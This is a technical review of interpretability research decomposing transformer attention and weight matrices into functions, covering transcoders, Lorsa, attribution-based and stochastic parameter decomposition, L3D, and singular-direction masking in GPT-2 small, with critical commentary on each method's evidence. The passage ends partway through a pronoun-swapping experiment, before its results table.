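The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, and several had almost identical weights over the heads. When the team restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between apparently unrelated tokens.

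Jermyn and colleagues consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition, which seems right. A feature that can mix patterns from all heads has more freedom than one tied to a single head, so it would fit somewhat better even if every function had its own head. This extra freedom doesn't explain the decline in readability as easily.

A related experiment used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The team compared one trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together with two trained on the layers separately. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same error. This is good evidence that the two layers carry shared information, but the team had chosen them because they contain the clearest induction heads. If heads in both layers copy the same thing, a joint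 dictionary represents it once instead of twice, so the saving would appear whether or not the heads divide a function between them.

Clustering the transcoder's features by their weights over the heads also gave some evidence on the rank of attention functions. Features with similar weights share an attention pattern, so a cluster of them may be one function that copies several directions. Cluster sizes followed a smooth power law at every number of clusters the team tried, for both the transcoder and the two-layer autoencoder. If functions came in two kinds, such as narrow skip-trigrams and broad copying, the clusters should have split into small and large groups. Rank one is therefore convenient for dividing attention into pieces, but these results don't suggest it is the natural rank of an attention function.

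### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a replacement layer to work by giving up on low rank in the QK matrices. In their method, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), each new head h has a reading vector w_v and a writing vector w_o, so its OV matrix has rank one. Its activity at position i is a single number,

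z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

and it writes z_i·w_o into the stream. At each position only the K heads with the largest z contribute. The training loss is just the squared difference from the original layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
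| Rank of each OV matrix, original / Lorsa | 64 / 1 | 128 / 1 |
| Maximum rank of each QK matrix, original / Lorsa | 64 / 64 | 128 / 128 |
| Separate QK matrices in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

The 12 original heads in a Pythia layer contain 12 × 64 = 768 rank-one OV pieces, and generally all of them contribute at every token. Lorsa has eight times as many pieces (6,144) but uses only 64 of them at each token.

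When He and colleagues reduced the rank of the QK matrices below that of the original heads, the error rose sharply, even with the total number of parameters held constant. Full-rank QK matrices for thousands of heads would take too many resources, so in Pythia, each group of 64 Lorsa heads shares one set. Such a group is almost the same as an ordinary attention head with only some of its 64 OV directions active at a time. The researchers treat its members as separate heads because they often have distinct functions, but list the sharing as a major limitation. They also suggest that some functions, such as induction, may need many QK directions.

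Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known ones. In Pythia, separate Lorsa heads perform induction for "you", for last names and for Italian text. The "you" head is narrower than an ordinary induction head but draws about equally on two of them in the original model, 5.0 and 5.7. The researchers also found successor heads, which continue number sequences, and heads that attend almost entirely to the start of the text. The version that He and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 adds subtoken induction heads, which work on characters instead of tokens. An ordinary induction head works only when the same token recurs, so it would miss a name that appears first as one token and later as several.

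Llama has a family of arithmetic heads. On "36+62=", three heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Another three heads identify 62 by its final 2 and by the ranges 55 to 99 and 38 to 63. Each head's rule is simple for addition, but it can change with the operation. One head responds when the second number ends in 4 in addition, when the smaller number ends in 4 in subtraction, and when the second number is 4, 24 or 40 in multiplication. These rules are clearly related, but a description of the head based on addition alone would be wrong for subtraction and multiplication.

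To score interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each head from the text where it was most active and then predict its activity on more text. They did the same for the contribution of each earlier token. In 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, with 100 heads or features in each sample, Lorsa scored significantly higher than sparse autoencoders six times and lower three times, with 15 ties. Scores for both fell in deeper layers. So Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as autoencoder features, and they also have a definite attention pattern, which autoencoder features lack.

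Lorsa leaves more of the attention output unexplained than autoencoders trained on the same layers. The comparison is a little unfair, because an autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to compute that vector from the layer's input. The two methods' errors tend to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens, and they point in similar directions. He and colleagues suggest that both methods miss the same things, perhaps very rare features or parts of the output that are dense or nonlinear. If some of the output really is dense, no set of sparsely active pieces will reproduce it. Most Lorsa heads were inactive, and early attempts to find pairs of Lorsa heads connected through queries or keys failed, although such connections are well established between ordinary heads.

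### Whether the original model computes these functions separately

Lorsa's training rewards matching the original output with few active heads, so it might find functions that the original doesn't compute separately. Suppose an original head copies an angle as its cosine and sine, which is one function with two directions. A replacement that allows only one active head per token could instead learn 12 heads, spaced 30 degrees apart, and use the nearest. It would miss only about 2% of the variance if all angles were equally common, and each new head would have a simple description, such as "angles near 60 degrees". The arithmetic heads that respond to ranges of numbers could have arisen this way.

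Lorsa is also separable by construction. Only the top K heads contribute to its output at a given position, so removing any combination of the others leaves that output unchanged. This property comes from the selection rule, which the original layer doesn't have, so it is not evidence about whether the original layer is separable.

He et al. projected each Lorsa head's output onto the outputs of the original heads and counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of it. About half the Lorsa heads needed one, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more. (Elsewhere in the paper, they put the share spread over several heads at about 25%, not half.) This shows where each Lorsa head's output comes from, but not whether the model uses the function or the training objective created it. The Lorsa layer's total output nearly matches the original layer's,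 so any set of directions that reproduced that total would also receive contributions from the original heads.

He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa just copies the original QK matrices. Lorsa left 11.3% of the output's variance unexplained when its QK matrices started from random values, 11.2% when they started from the original matrices and were trained further, and 12.4% when the original matrices were kept fixed. They conclude that Lorsa learns something that the original QK matrices don't contain. This counters the criticism that Lorsa is only a sparse rewriting of the OV matrices, but it strengthens the objection about faithfulness, since the learned heads can attend in ways that no original head does. The small difference between the results eases that concern, because Lorsa still explained nearly 88% of the variance with the original QK matrices fixed, so most of what it explains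 doesn't depend on new attention patterns.

The Fudan team has since combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP layers, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace circuits through both in Qwen3-1.7B. These circuits describe the replacement model rather than the original. Removing a Lorsa head's output from the residual stream shows whether later layers respond to that direction, but the original model has no corresponding set of weights to delete. Deletion would be possible with subcomponents that add up to the original weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues later found some that span several heads.

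## Learning the pieces of a weight matrix from behaviour, 2025

To delete one function from a trained model, a researcher needs pieces that add up to the model's weights. Singular directions meet this requirement, but a matrix has only as many of them as its rank, and a layer may perform more functions than that. In 2025, a group at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, began to learn the pieces from the model's behaviour. Their methods adjust a large set of candidate pieces until they sum to the weights and a few are enough to reproduce the model's output on any one input.

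### More functions than dimensions

Computation in superposition extends superposition from features to functions. A layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons if few of those functions matter on any one input. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a network with one hidden layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of m features, with a small error. The number of neurons it needs grows roughly as m^(2/3), so eight times as many features need about four times as many neurons, although they form about 64 times as many pairs.

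*Ping pong computation in superposition*, an online post, gives a construction that has no error as long as only one circuit runs at a time. It divides each layer into blocks of neurons. The input consists of a vector x and labels for two blocks, i and j, and x starts in block i. Weights applied to the label of j add a large negative number to every block in the next layer except j, so ReLU sets those blocks to zero. Block j receives a function of x that the designer can choose separately for each pair of blocks. The signal returns to block i in the following layer and keeps alternating between the two blocks.

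Eight blocks give 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues described a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. A matrix between two such layers has rank at most 21, so its SVD has at most 21 terms and cannot list all 64 circuits separately.

The circuits are nevertheless separable. When the signal goes from block 3 to block 7, the weights from block 3 to the other blocks also produce numbers, but the large negative bias wipes them out, so deleting any combination of the unused circuits leaves the output unchanged.

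The construction also shows that a rank-one piece can contain several functions. The eight circuits that start in block 3 all read the same neuron, so their sum is also a rank-one matrix. Whether the weights are split into eight pieces, one per starting block, or into 64 circuits, each input uses one piece. Minimising only the number of pieces in use therefore does not favour the finer split, so the 2026 method also penalises pieces that are active too often.

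A hand-built network is weak evidence about trained ones. In the comments, the post's author also questioned whether counting circuits in this setup makes sense, because the label could instead encode the chosen circuit's weights and the network could run a single general-purpose emulator. A reader who had found the construction useful agreed that this was a good argument against the setup.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

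*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of parameter components P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. Each component has the same length as θ, so it can include weights from several layers and represent a function spread across them.

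This assumes that the weights of separate functions add. In an online discussion of the follow-up paper, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, one participant objected that superposition means using the same weights for several computations at once. Another replied that in the existing constructions the circuits' weights do sum to the network's weights, even though the circuits interfere. They interfere because one circuit's weights also respond to another's activity. *Circuits in Superposition 2* identifies this leakage from active circuits into inactive ones as the main source of error in its construction.

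APD trains the components with three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It then sums the k components with the largest estimates, runs the network with only that sum as its weights, and measures how far the output is from the original network's output.

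The simplicity loss raises each singular value of the active components to a power p between 0 and 1 and adds the results. With p = ½, a matrix with a single singular value of 4 has a loss of 2, while a matrix with four singular values of 1 has a loss of 4. This favours components of low rank that span few layers.

Each loss excludes a trivial solution. Without the simplicity loss, the whole network could be a single component. Without the minimality loss, each individual weight could be a component, and the network would need a great many of them on every input. Without the faithfulness loss, the components could form a different network that gives the same answers.

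The main test case is a toy model that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. It squeezes five features into two dimensions and then tries to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. If few features are on at a time, training often arranges the columns as a regular pentagon. Take columns of length 1 at angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and turn on only feature 1, with value 1. Then WᵀWx lists the cosines of the angles between column 1 and each of the five columns:

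(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

With a bias of −0.31, the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The model recovers the right feature at reduced strength, and slightly longer columns would correct the strength.

W has rank 2, so its SVD has two pieces. For a regular pentagon, their singular values are equal, so their directions are arbitrary. A better split has five pieces, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. On the input above, four of these pieces act on features that are off, so they contribute nothing. The corresponding pieces of Wᵀ do contribute, but the bias and ReLU remove their effect, so deleting them doesn't change the output either.

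This depends on inputs being sparse. If features 1 and 3 are both on, their columns add up to 0.62 times the column of feature 2, which lies halfway between them. The output is then (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which wrongly has only feature 2 on. Reproducing that output requires the feature 2 piece of Wᵀ, although feature 2 is off in the input. The five pieces can therefore be separated by feature only while interference stays below the threshold that the bias sets.

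APD recovered the directions of the five columns almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the recovered columns were about 11% too short. For 40 features in ten dimensions, the cosine similarity was 0.996 and the columns were about 6% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty, which rewards small singular values, caused the shrinkage. They also found training brittle in the two-dimensional case, and had to change how they calculated the attributions to get these results.

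They next trained an MLP layer with 50 neurons to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs, a task they call compressed computation. The network adds its input xᵢ automatically, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions.

The group then tested removing many components at once by ablating random halves of them. The error rose little when the group kept the components for the active inputs, and a great deal when it removed those components. However, some components had partly taken on a second function, and removing one raised the error when its second input was active. When the group divided the 50 neurons between two layers, more of the components represented two functions.

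APD is impractical for language models, mainly because every component is as large as the network. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so a thousand components would contain 124 billion numbers. The researcher also has to choose k, the number of active components, and the method works only within a narrow range of settings.

Relying on gradients is a further weakness, because they measure the effect of small changes. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, a small change in its QK weights barely affects its attention, so the gradient is close to zero even though deleting those weights could destroy the pattern.

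### Stochastic parameter decomposition

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

where V_c is a reading direction, U_c is a writing direction, and C can be larger than the rank of W. For an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix.

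SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the choice of k with causal importance, a learned score between 0 and 1 for how far the output on a given input depends on keeping a subcomponent. A training step works as follows:

1. Run the original network on an input. For each subcomponent, take the dot product of V_c with the vector that enters its matrix.
2. Feed this number into a small MLP that belongs to the subcomponent, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. The result is the causal importance g_c.
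3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and calculate the mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c.
4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add them up to get new weight matrices, and run the network again with these matrices.
5. Compare the two outputs, then adjust the subcomponents and the small MLPs to reduce the total loss.

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength. One with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full, and one with importance 0.95 can lose at most 5%. The total loss is

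L = L_faith + β₁L_recon + β₂L_layer + β₃Σ|g_c|^p

L_faith is again the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. L_recon is the difference between the two outputs, measured by KL divergence for language models. L_layer measures the same difference when SPD masks only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. The last term pushes importance scores towards zero. Without it, SPD could give every subcomponent a score of 1 and reproduce the original perfectly.

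The random masks reveal pieces that cancel each other, which a test that removes all the supposedly idle pieces together would miss. Suppose one piece writes a vector d and another writes −d. If SPD gives both a score of 0, their masks will differ by a third on average, which adds an error of about a third of d. SPD has to raise their scores to avoid that error.

If either of two pieces could produce the answer alone, as with the name movers and their backups, SPD's random masks will sometimes weaken both. SPD therefore has to mark at least one as important, even though removing only that one would not change the answer.

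But random masks rarely produce the worst combinations. If 30 of 60 idle pieces each write d and the other 30 each write −d, the typical error under random masks is only about 2.2 times d, because most of the deviations cancel. Deleting only the 30 negative pieces gives an error of 30 times d, but random sampling will practically never produce that combination. According to the 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, no earlier application of SPD had tested performance under adversarially chosen masks, so the 2025 results support separability only under typical removals.

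In the five-feature toy model, five of SPD's 20 subcomponents matched the columns of W, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within 1% of the correct value. The other 15 were negligible. SPD did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions. It avoids APD's shrinkage because it penalises the importance scores instead of the singular values.

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a 2-by-2 identity matrix between W and Wᵀ. An identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so the model needs all of it on almost every input. SPD again found five pieces for W, and it found two for the identity matrix. Any two perpendicular directions would work equally well for those two pieces, which together form one component of rank 2. APD failed on this model.

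Sparse replacement layers such as Lorsa can keep dividing one smooth function into narrower pieces, and the identity matrix is a test case for this problem. SPD gains nothing from this division. Twelve rank-one pieces in different directions could also sum to the identity matrix, but they would overlap, and nearly all of them would contribute to any given input.

### A disputed test of computation in superposition

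The two methods gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split its input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, while SPD found 50 that were active together on every input, effectively one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD's result came from a poor choice of k. But they had been unsure of the correct answer beforehand, so the output matrix wasn't a test against known functions.

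SPD's decomposition also depended on β₃, the weight of the importance penalty. When β₃ was too low, a single input activated many pieces of the input matrix. When it was too high, the output matrix split into roughly one piece per function, much as in APD, but importance scores fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. The error can therefore help identify a bad setting, though in a language model nobody knows in advance what the right pieces look like.

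SPD also worked on networks with about 50 neurons spread over two or three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers. The results varied with the random starting values.

Later work questioned whether this network computes in superposition at all. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, point to its embedding, which represents the 100 inputs by random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream. These directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the others. The group showed that the network is equivalent to an MLP layer trained on

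y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M corrects for the leakage. A layer that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of about 0.083 per function. (For x drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6, and only half the functions incur that loss.) The trained network beat this figure, which had suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions.

Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when they set M to zero. With sparse inputs, the advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the 50 neurons mostly used M's 50 strongest directions. The network probably did better by correcting the leakage. Part of its mechanism remains unexplained, since weights built from M alone beat the simple baseline but not the trained network.

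The 100 input pieces may still describe that network correctly, but they no longer show that APD and SPD can separate functions that a trained network computes in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) offers a replacement test. It trains a similar network on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, so ignoring half the functions leads to a high loss. Each feature then uses its own combination of neurons, like a binary codeword. Networks with hand-designed codewords came within about 10 to 20% of the trained network's loss, which supports this description.

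### An induction circuit and two facts in GPT-2

Christensen and Smith (2025) were the first to apply SPD to transformers, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a two-layer, attention-only model with one head per layer on sequences of 64 tokens. A special token s appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict m, the token that followed the first s. This takes the two steps of an induction head. In the first layer, m attends to the s before it, and in the second, the final s attends to m and copies it.

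SPD's original importance function processes each position separately, so it would give two identical tokens the same score even if only one mattered. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer to the importance function, which lets a subcomponent's score depend on the rest of the sequence. SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix. The table shows how many it used in total.

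| Matrix | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 1 |
| Value | 1 | 11 |

A single subcomponent suits each of these matrices because its task needs only a yes-or-no signal, which one direction can carry. The first value matrix only has to record that m follows s, and the second query and key matrices only have to match the final s with a token that carries this record.

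The second value matrix has to transmit which of 128 tokens m is. With only one direction, each token would be a number on a line and every output logit would change linearly with that number, so neighbouring tokens would be hard to tell apart. Christensen and Smith likewise attribute the 11 subcomponents to the need to keep 128 identities distinct. The model's stream has 16 dimensions, so this matrix uses most of the available space.

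On average, about five of the 11 pieces were active at m. There are 462 ways to choose five pieces from 11, more than enough to give each of the 128 tokens its own combination. The pieces might therefore identify tokens only in combination, with each piece shared by many tokens, in which case no piece could be interpreted on its own. Together they would form one function with many directions, like the copying channel of an ordinary induction head.

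The decomposition reproduced the model's output almost exactly and was smaller than one obtained by repeatedly removing the weakest singular directions. Its first-layer attention was less accurate, with an average KL divergence of 0.385 from the original attention pattern, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Only m's attention to s matters in the first layer, so the higher divergence may come from irrelevant positions. But the new importance function could also be performing part of the model's computation. Its input is the whole sequence, so it can locate m and keep the query subcomponent only at that position. Random masks limit this because they often leave the subcomponent partly active at other positions.

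For GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD needed 96 active subcomponents for both. In the MLP of the first layer, two subcomponents were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". The researchers then suppressed these directions in the original weights with the edit

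W − (uᵀWv)uvᵀ

where u and v are the writing and reading directions, scaled to length 1. The edits made the correct sport much less likely for the athlete in question and had little effect on the other athlete or on a set of 100 unrelated facts. For Bryant, the effect was strongest when they suppressed one direction for the first name and one for the last. After the edit for Woods, the model could still name him when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

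The edit has a selective effect in a real language model, but it removes everything W does between the two directions, not only the learned subcomponent. That includes contributions from other subcomponents that overlap with those directions. The study also doesn't test whether other sentences about the same athletes use the same subcomponents.

Two sentences leave most of the network unused, which allows what Christensen and Smith call cheating. SPD could place a few new rank-one pieces in the last layer that output "golf" or "basketball", and mark everything else as unimportant. The last layer often kept more active subcomponents than it should, while the others became very sparse. To discourage cheating, the researchers added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced and the rest of GPT-2 intact. A new mechanism then can't rely on the other decomposed layers, and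 may clash with the original weights. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for faithfulness comes largely from ablations.

They also tested whether a successful edit reveals where a fact is stored. Results from another method had suggested that the basketball fact could be edited in any of the first six MLP layers. But GPT-2 still predicted basketball after they removed the entire layer where editing worked best. Removing the first MLP layer did stop the prediction, but it also ruins the model in general, so this result is weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

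### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Rank-one subcomponents are a poor fit for functions that need many directions, and researchers using SPD have to group the subcomponents afterwards. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method that allows pieces of higher rank from the start. L3D compares the model's outputs on one input and on another chosen at random, then computes the gradient of the difference, which shows how small weight changes would increase or reduce it. L3D then learns a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient.

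L3D also recovered the five functions in the pentagon model, though with a reconstruction error of 19%. To test higher ranks, Chrisman and colleagues trained a network on 30 inputs in six groups of five, where the inputs in a group were always on or off together. They allowed L3D eight rank-3 subnetworks, of which six matched the groups and two went unused. Each group's function should have rank 5, but rank-1 subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-5 ones, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that L3D has found a function's true rank.

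L3D's subnetworks describe possible changes to the weights and don't have to add up to the weights. L3D therefore can't test separability by deleting pieces of the original model, as SPD does, but it can test whether one function can change while the others stay the same. In a network that squares each of five inputs, moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed one output, and the others began to change only after large moves.

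Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention layer of a language model into 100 subnetworks. The model had 8 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. One subnetwork affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank", and another the prediction of "head" after "shook his". Most of the 100 seemed interpretable to the researchers, but the reconstruction error was 40%. They had chosen the number of subnetworks and their ranks more or less arbitrarily. Like APD, the method relies on gradients, so it can miss weights that matter only when changed by a large amount.

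## Several functions inside one attention head, tested in November 2025

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad et al., NeurIPS 2025) keeps the singular directions of GPT-2 small's own matrices and learns which of them a task uses, whereas SPD and L3D learn new directions from a model's behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a single attention head carries out several independent computations, each along its own singular direction.

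### One matrix for weights and biases

GPT-2 adds constant vectors, or biases, to its queries, keys, values and outputs. With biases b_Q and b_K, the attention score between positions i and j, before scaling, is

(W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀ(W_K x_j + b_K) = x_iᵀW_QᵀW_K x_j + x_iᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_QᵀW_K x_j + b_Qᵀb_K

Ahmad and colleagues put a 1 in front of each stream vector and the biases in front of the weights, which turns the four terms into one product:

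(1, x_i)ᵀ M (1, x_j), where M = [b_Q W_Q]ᵀ[b_K W_K]

M is a 769 × 769 matrix but has rank 64. The group treats the OV matrices the same way and assigns each head a twelfth of its layer's output bias, which raises the rank to 65. For the MLPs, the group treats the input and output matrices separately and leaves GELU between them.

The second and fourth terms of the score depend only on position i. They add the same amount for every token that i could attend to, so the softmax cancels them. Part of M therefore has no effect on attention, but it still influences the singular directions the SVD returns.

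### A mask for every direction

The SVDs of all these matrices give about 37,000 directions, and each direction k gets a mask m_k between 0 and 1. Training leaves GPT-2's weights alone and adjusts the masks to minimise

L = KL(P‖P_m) + λ Σ m_k

where P is the original model's output distribution, P_m is the masked model's, and λ is 0.00015. The first term keeps the output close to the original, and the second pushes every mask towards 0. A direction has one mask for all prompts of a task, whereas SPD's causal importance can change from one token to the next.

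A mask of 0 has different meanings in different matrices. For OV and MLP matrices, the group pairs each prompt with a corrupted version, a slightly altered sentence with a different answer. If x is the vector that reaches the matrix on the original prompt and x′ the one from a run on the corrupted prompt, the masked matrix outputs

Σ σ_k u_k (v_k · (m_k x + (1 − m_k)x′))

where v_k is the reading direction and u_k the writing direction. In QK matrices, the mask simply scales the direction, and the rest disappears.

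Suppose a direction has strength 2. In an OV matrix, let the input's component along v be 3 on the original prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. In a QK matrix, let the query component be 3 and the key component 1.

| Mask | OV or MLP direction writes | QK direction adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6u | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2u | 3 |
| 0 | −2u | 0 |

Ahmad and colleagues treat QK matrices differently because all of a head's scores enter one softmax, where scores from corrupted tokens would compete with the real ones. They also point out that if a corrupted token happened to produce nearly the same score as the original, training would lower the mask of a useful direction.

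This second problem also affects the OV and MLP matrices. If a direction has the same activation on both prompts, its mask can fall to 0 without changing the output, because the direction still writes the same vector. In the pronoun task, for example, the strongest OV direction of head 11.7 has strength 22.07 and raises tokens such as "her" and "herself". Its average activation is 0.755 when the right answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she", so it writes a vector of length about 17 in both cases. Its mask is 0.000013. The researchers reasonably conclude that this direction doesn't help to choose the pronoun. But deleting it would remove a large contribution towards feminine words from every prompt, which could easily change the answer. For these matrices, "pruned" means that a direction doesn't distinguish a prompt from its corrupted version, but the model may still need it.

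### How well the pruned model matches

The group tested IOI and two other tasks. One used greater-than prompts such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", where any ending above 14 is correct. The other used pronoun prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", where the answer is "he". The group trained the masks on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts per task and counted a direction as kept if its mask was above 0.01. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the pruned and full models predict the same token.

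| Task | Directions pruned | KL divergence | Accuracy, pruned / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is good. On IOI, the pruned model loses nine points of accuracy, and its KL divergence is about the same as if the original model gave two tokens 50% each and the pruned model gave them 79% and 21%. On greater-than prompts, the two models make the same prediction only a third of the time. Exact match is a harsh measure for this task because 85 two-digit endings are above 14, so two models that both favour a later year can easily differ on which one. But without an accuracy figure, nobody can tell whether the pruned model still picks later years, so the claim that pruning had minimal impact has little support on this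 task.

The percentages also make the remaining part sound smaller than it is. Pruning 91.3% of the directions leaves about 3,200. The 26 heads of the original IOI circuit have 129 directions each in their QK and OV matrices, or 3,354 in all. A count of this size could therefore come from keeping a few dozen whole heads and discarding everything else. (Ahmad and colleagues also give a figure of 98.7% for IOI, but it includes directions whose strength is zero by design.)

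The QK masks are highest in the known name movers, the backup name movers and the heads that lower the correct name's logit, and close to zero in most heads outside the circuit. The masks were trained without information about the circuit, so this agreement is a useful check on the method. Within a head, usually only a minority of directions have high masks. This suggests that the circuit's heads use only part of their capacity on IOI, as Franco and Crovella had found with a different method.

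According to Ahmad and colleagues, the learned masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping either the strongest directions or randomly chosen ones. Their results table omits both baselines, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Neither baseline tests whether singular directions are the right ones to mask. Testing that would require rotating each head's 64 directions at random, training masks on the rotated set in the same way, and checking whether the KL divergence increased.

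### Directions 1, 7 and 28 of head 9.6

Head 9.6 is one of the three name movers, and the group examined its QK matrix most closely. They numbered the matrix's directions by strength, starting from 1, and labeled each by the tokens that score high on it.

| Direction | Mask | Scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | High for the first token of the prompt, negligible or negative for the rest | Start of the sequence |
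| 7 | 0.64 | +3.52 on average for names, −4.44 for action words such as "went" | Entities versus actions |
| 28 | 0.97 | 4.05 to 5.68 for first mentions of names, 0.50 for "the" | Salience of entities |

Direction 7 has the clearest pattern. The scores of an average name and an average action word differ by about 8 points. Division by 8 reduces this gap to about 1, which the softmax turns into roughly 2.7 times as much attention. Direction 28 fits its label less well. On this direction, "and" scores 2.92 to 3.85, higher than the second mentions of Kevin and Marilyn at 2.07, and "to" scores nearly as high as those mentions, at 1.93.

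None of the three directions explains how the head chooses the name that occurs only once, the behaviour it is known for. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", direction 7 scores "Jerry" at 2.87 and "Mary" at 2.78, so it barely separates them. Direction 28 favours first mentions, and both names have one. The choice must depend on other directions, including whichever ones read the S-inhibition signal.

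The contributions of all 64 directions add up to one score per token, and these scores determine a single attention pattern. The three directions are therefore better described as criteria for a single choice than as separate functions. Because the softmax exponentiates the sum, the effect of deleting one direction depends on the others. If direction 7 already leaves a verb with almost no attention, deleting another direction that lowers verbs' scores will change little.

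In the other two name movers, the group found some directions with similar roles and some that share a role:

- In head 9.9, directions 1 and 7 both pick out the first token. Direction 51 favours names that appear early, and direction 16 scores second mentions 2.31 points lower than first mentions, which would cut their attention by about a quarter.
- In head 10.0, directions 1 and 5 pick out the first token, and direction 7 separates names from verbs as it does in head 9.6. Direction 20 scores the correct name higher in 54 to 59% of prompts.

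The researchers compare the last figure to the model's success rate on IOI. But choosing at random between two names would be right half the time, while the full model is right 79% of the time in their own test.

In the greater-than task, many directions do the same job. To answer, the model has to attend to the last two digits of the year in the prompt. Six directions of head 9.1 each give that token the highest score in at least 73% of prompts. Five of them have masks of 1. The sixth, direction 26, has a mask of 0.00003, although it scores the token highest in 91% of prompts, more often than three of the other five. In head 6.9, directions 7 and 18 both score the year highest in 83% of prompts, and their masks are 0.000007 and 0.15 respectively. So a direction's scores don't predict whether the pruned model will use it. Ahmad and colleagues describe these directions as redundant, which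 is probably right, but such redundancy is evidence against singular directions having separate functions.

### Swapping the pronoun directions

The OV matrices offer better evidence that one head can perform two functions. When the researchers passed writing directions through the unembedding matrix, the strongest direction of head 9.7 gave "their" and "they", and the second gave "his", "he" and "himself". An SVD is most likely to mix the directions a model uses when their strengths are close, as they are here (9.23 and 8.87), yet neither list mixes the two kinds of pronoun. Again, directions and functions don't match one to one, since head 10.9 has two directions that both give "her" and "she".

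A list of a direction's top tokens describes its effect for only one sign of its activation. The "he" direction of head 9.7 has an average activation of 0.115 on prompts whose answer is "he" and −0.453 on prompts whose answer is "she". Its effect is about four times as large on the "she" prompts, where it lowers the logit of "he".

To test whether these directions control the answer, the group replaced each one's activation a with its average a′ over prompts of the other gender. They added (a′ − a)σu to the residual stream after the last layer, then repeated the experiment with σ multiplied by up to 20. The table shows how often the model switched pronouns, among prompts where it had first predicted the correct one.

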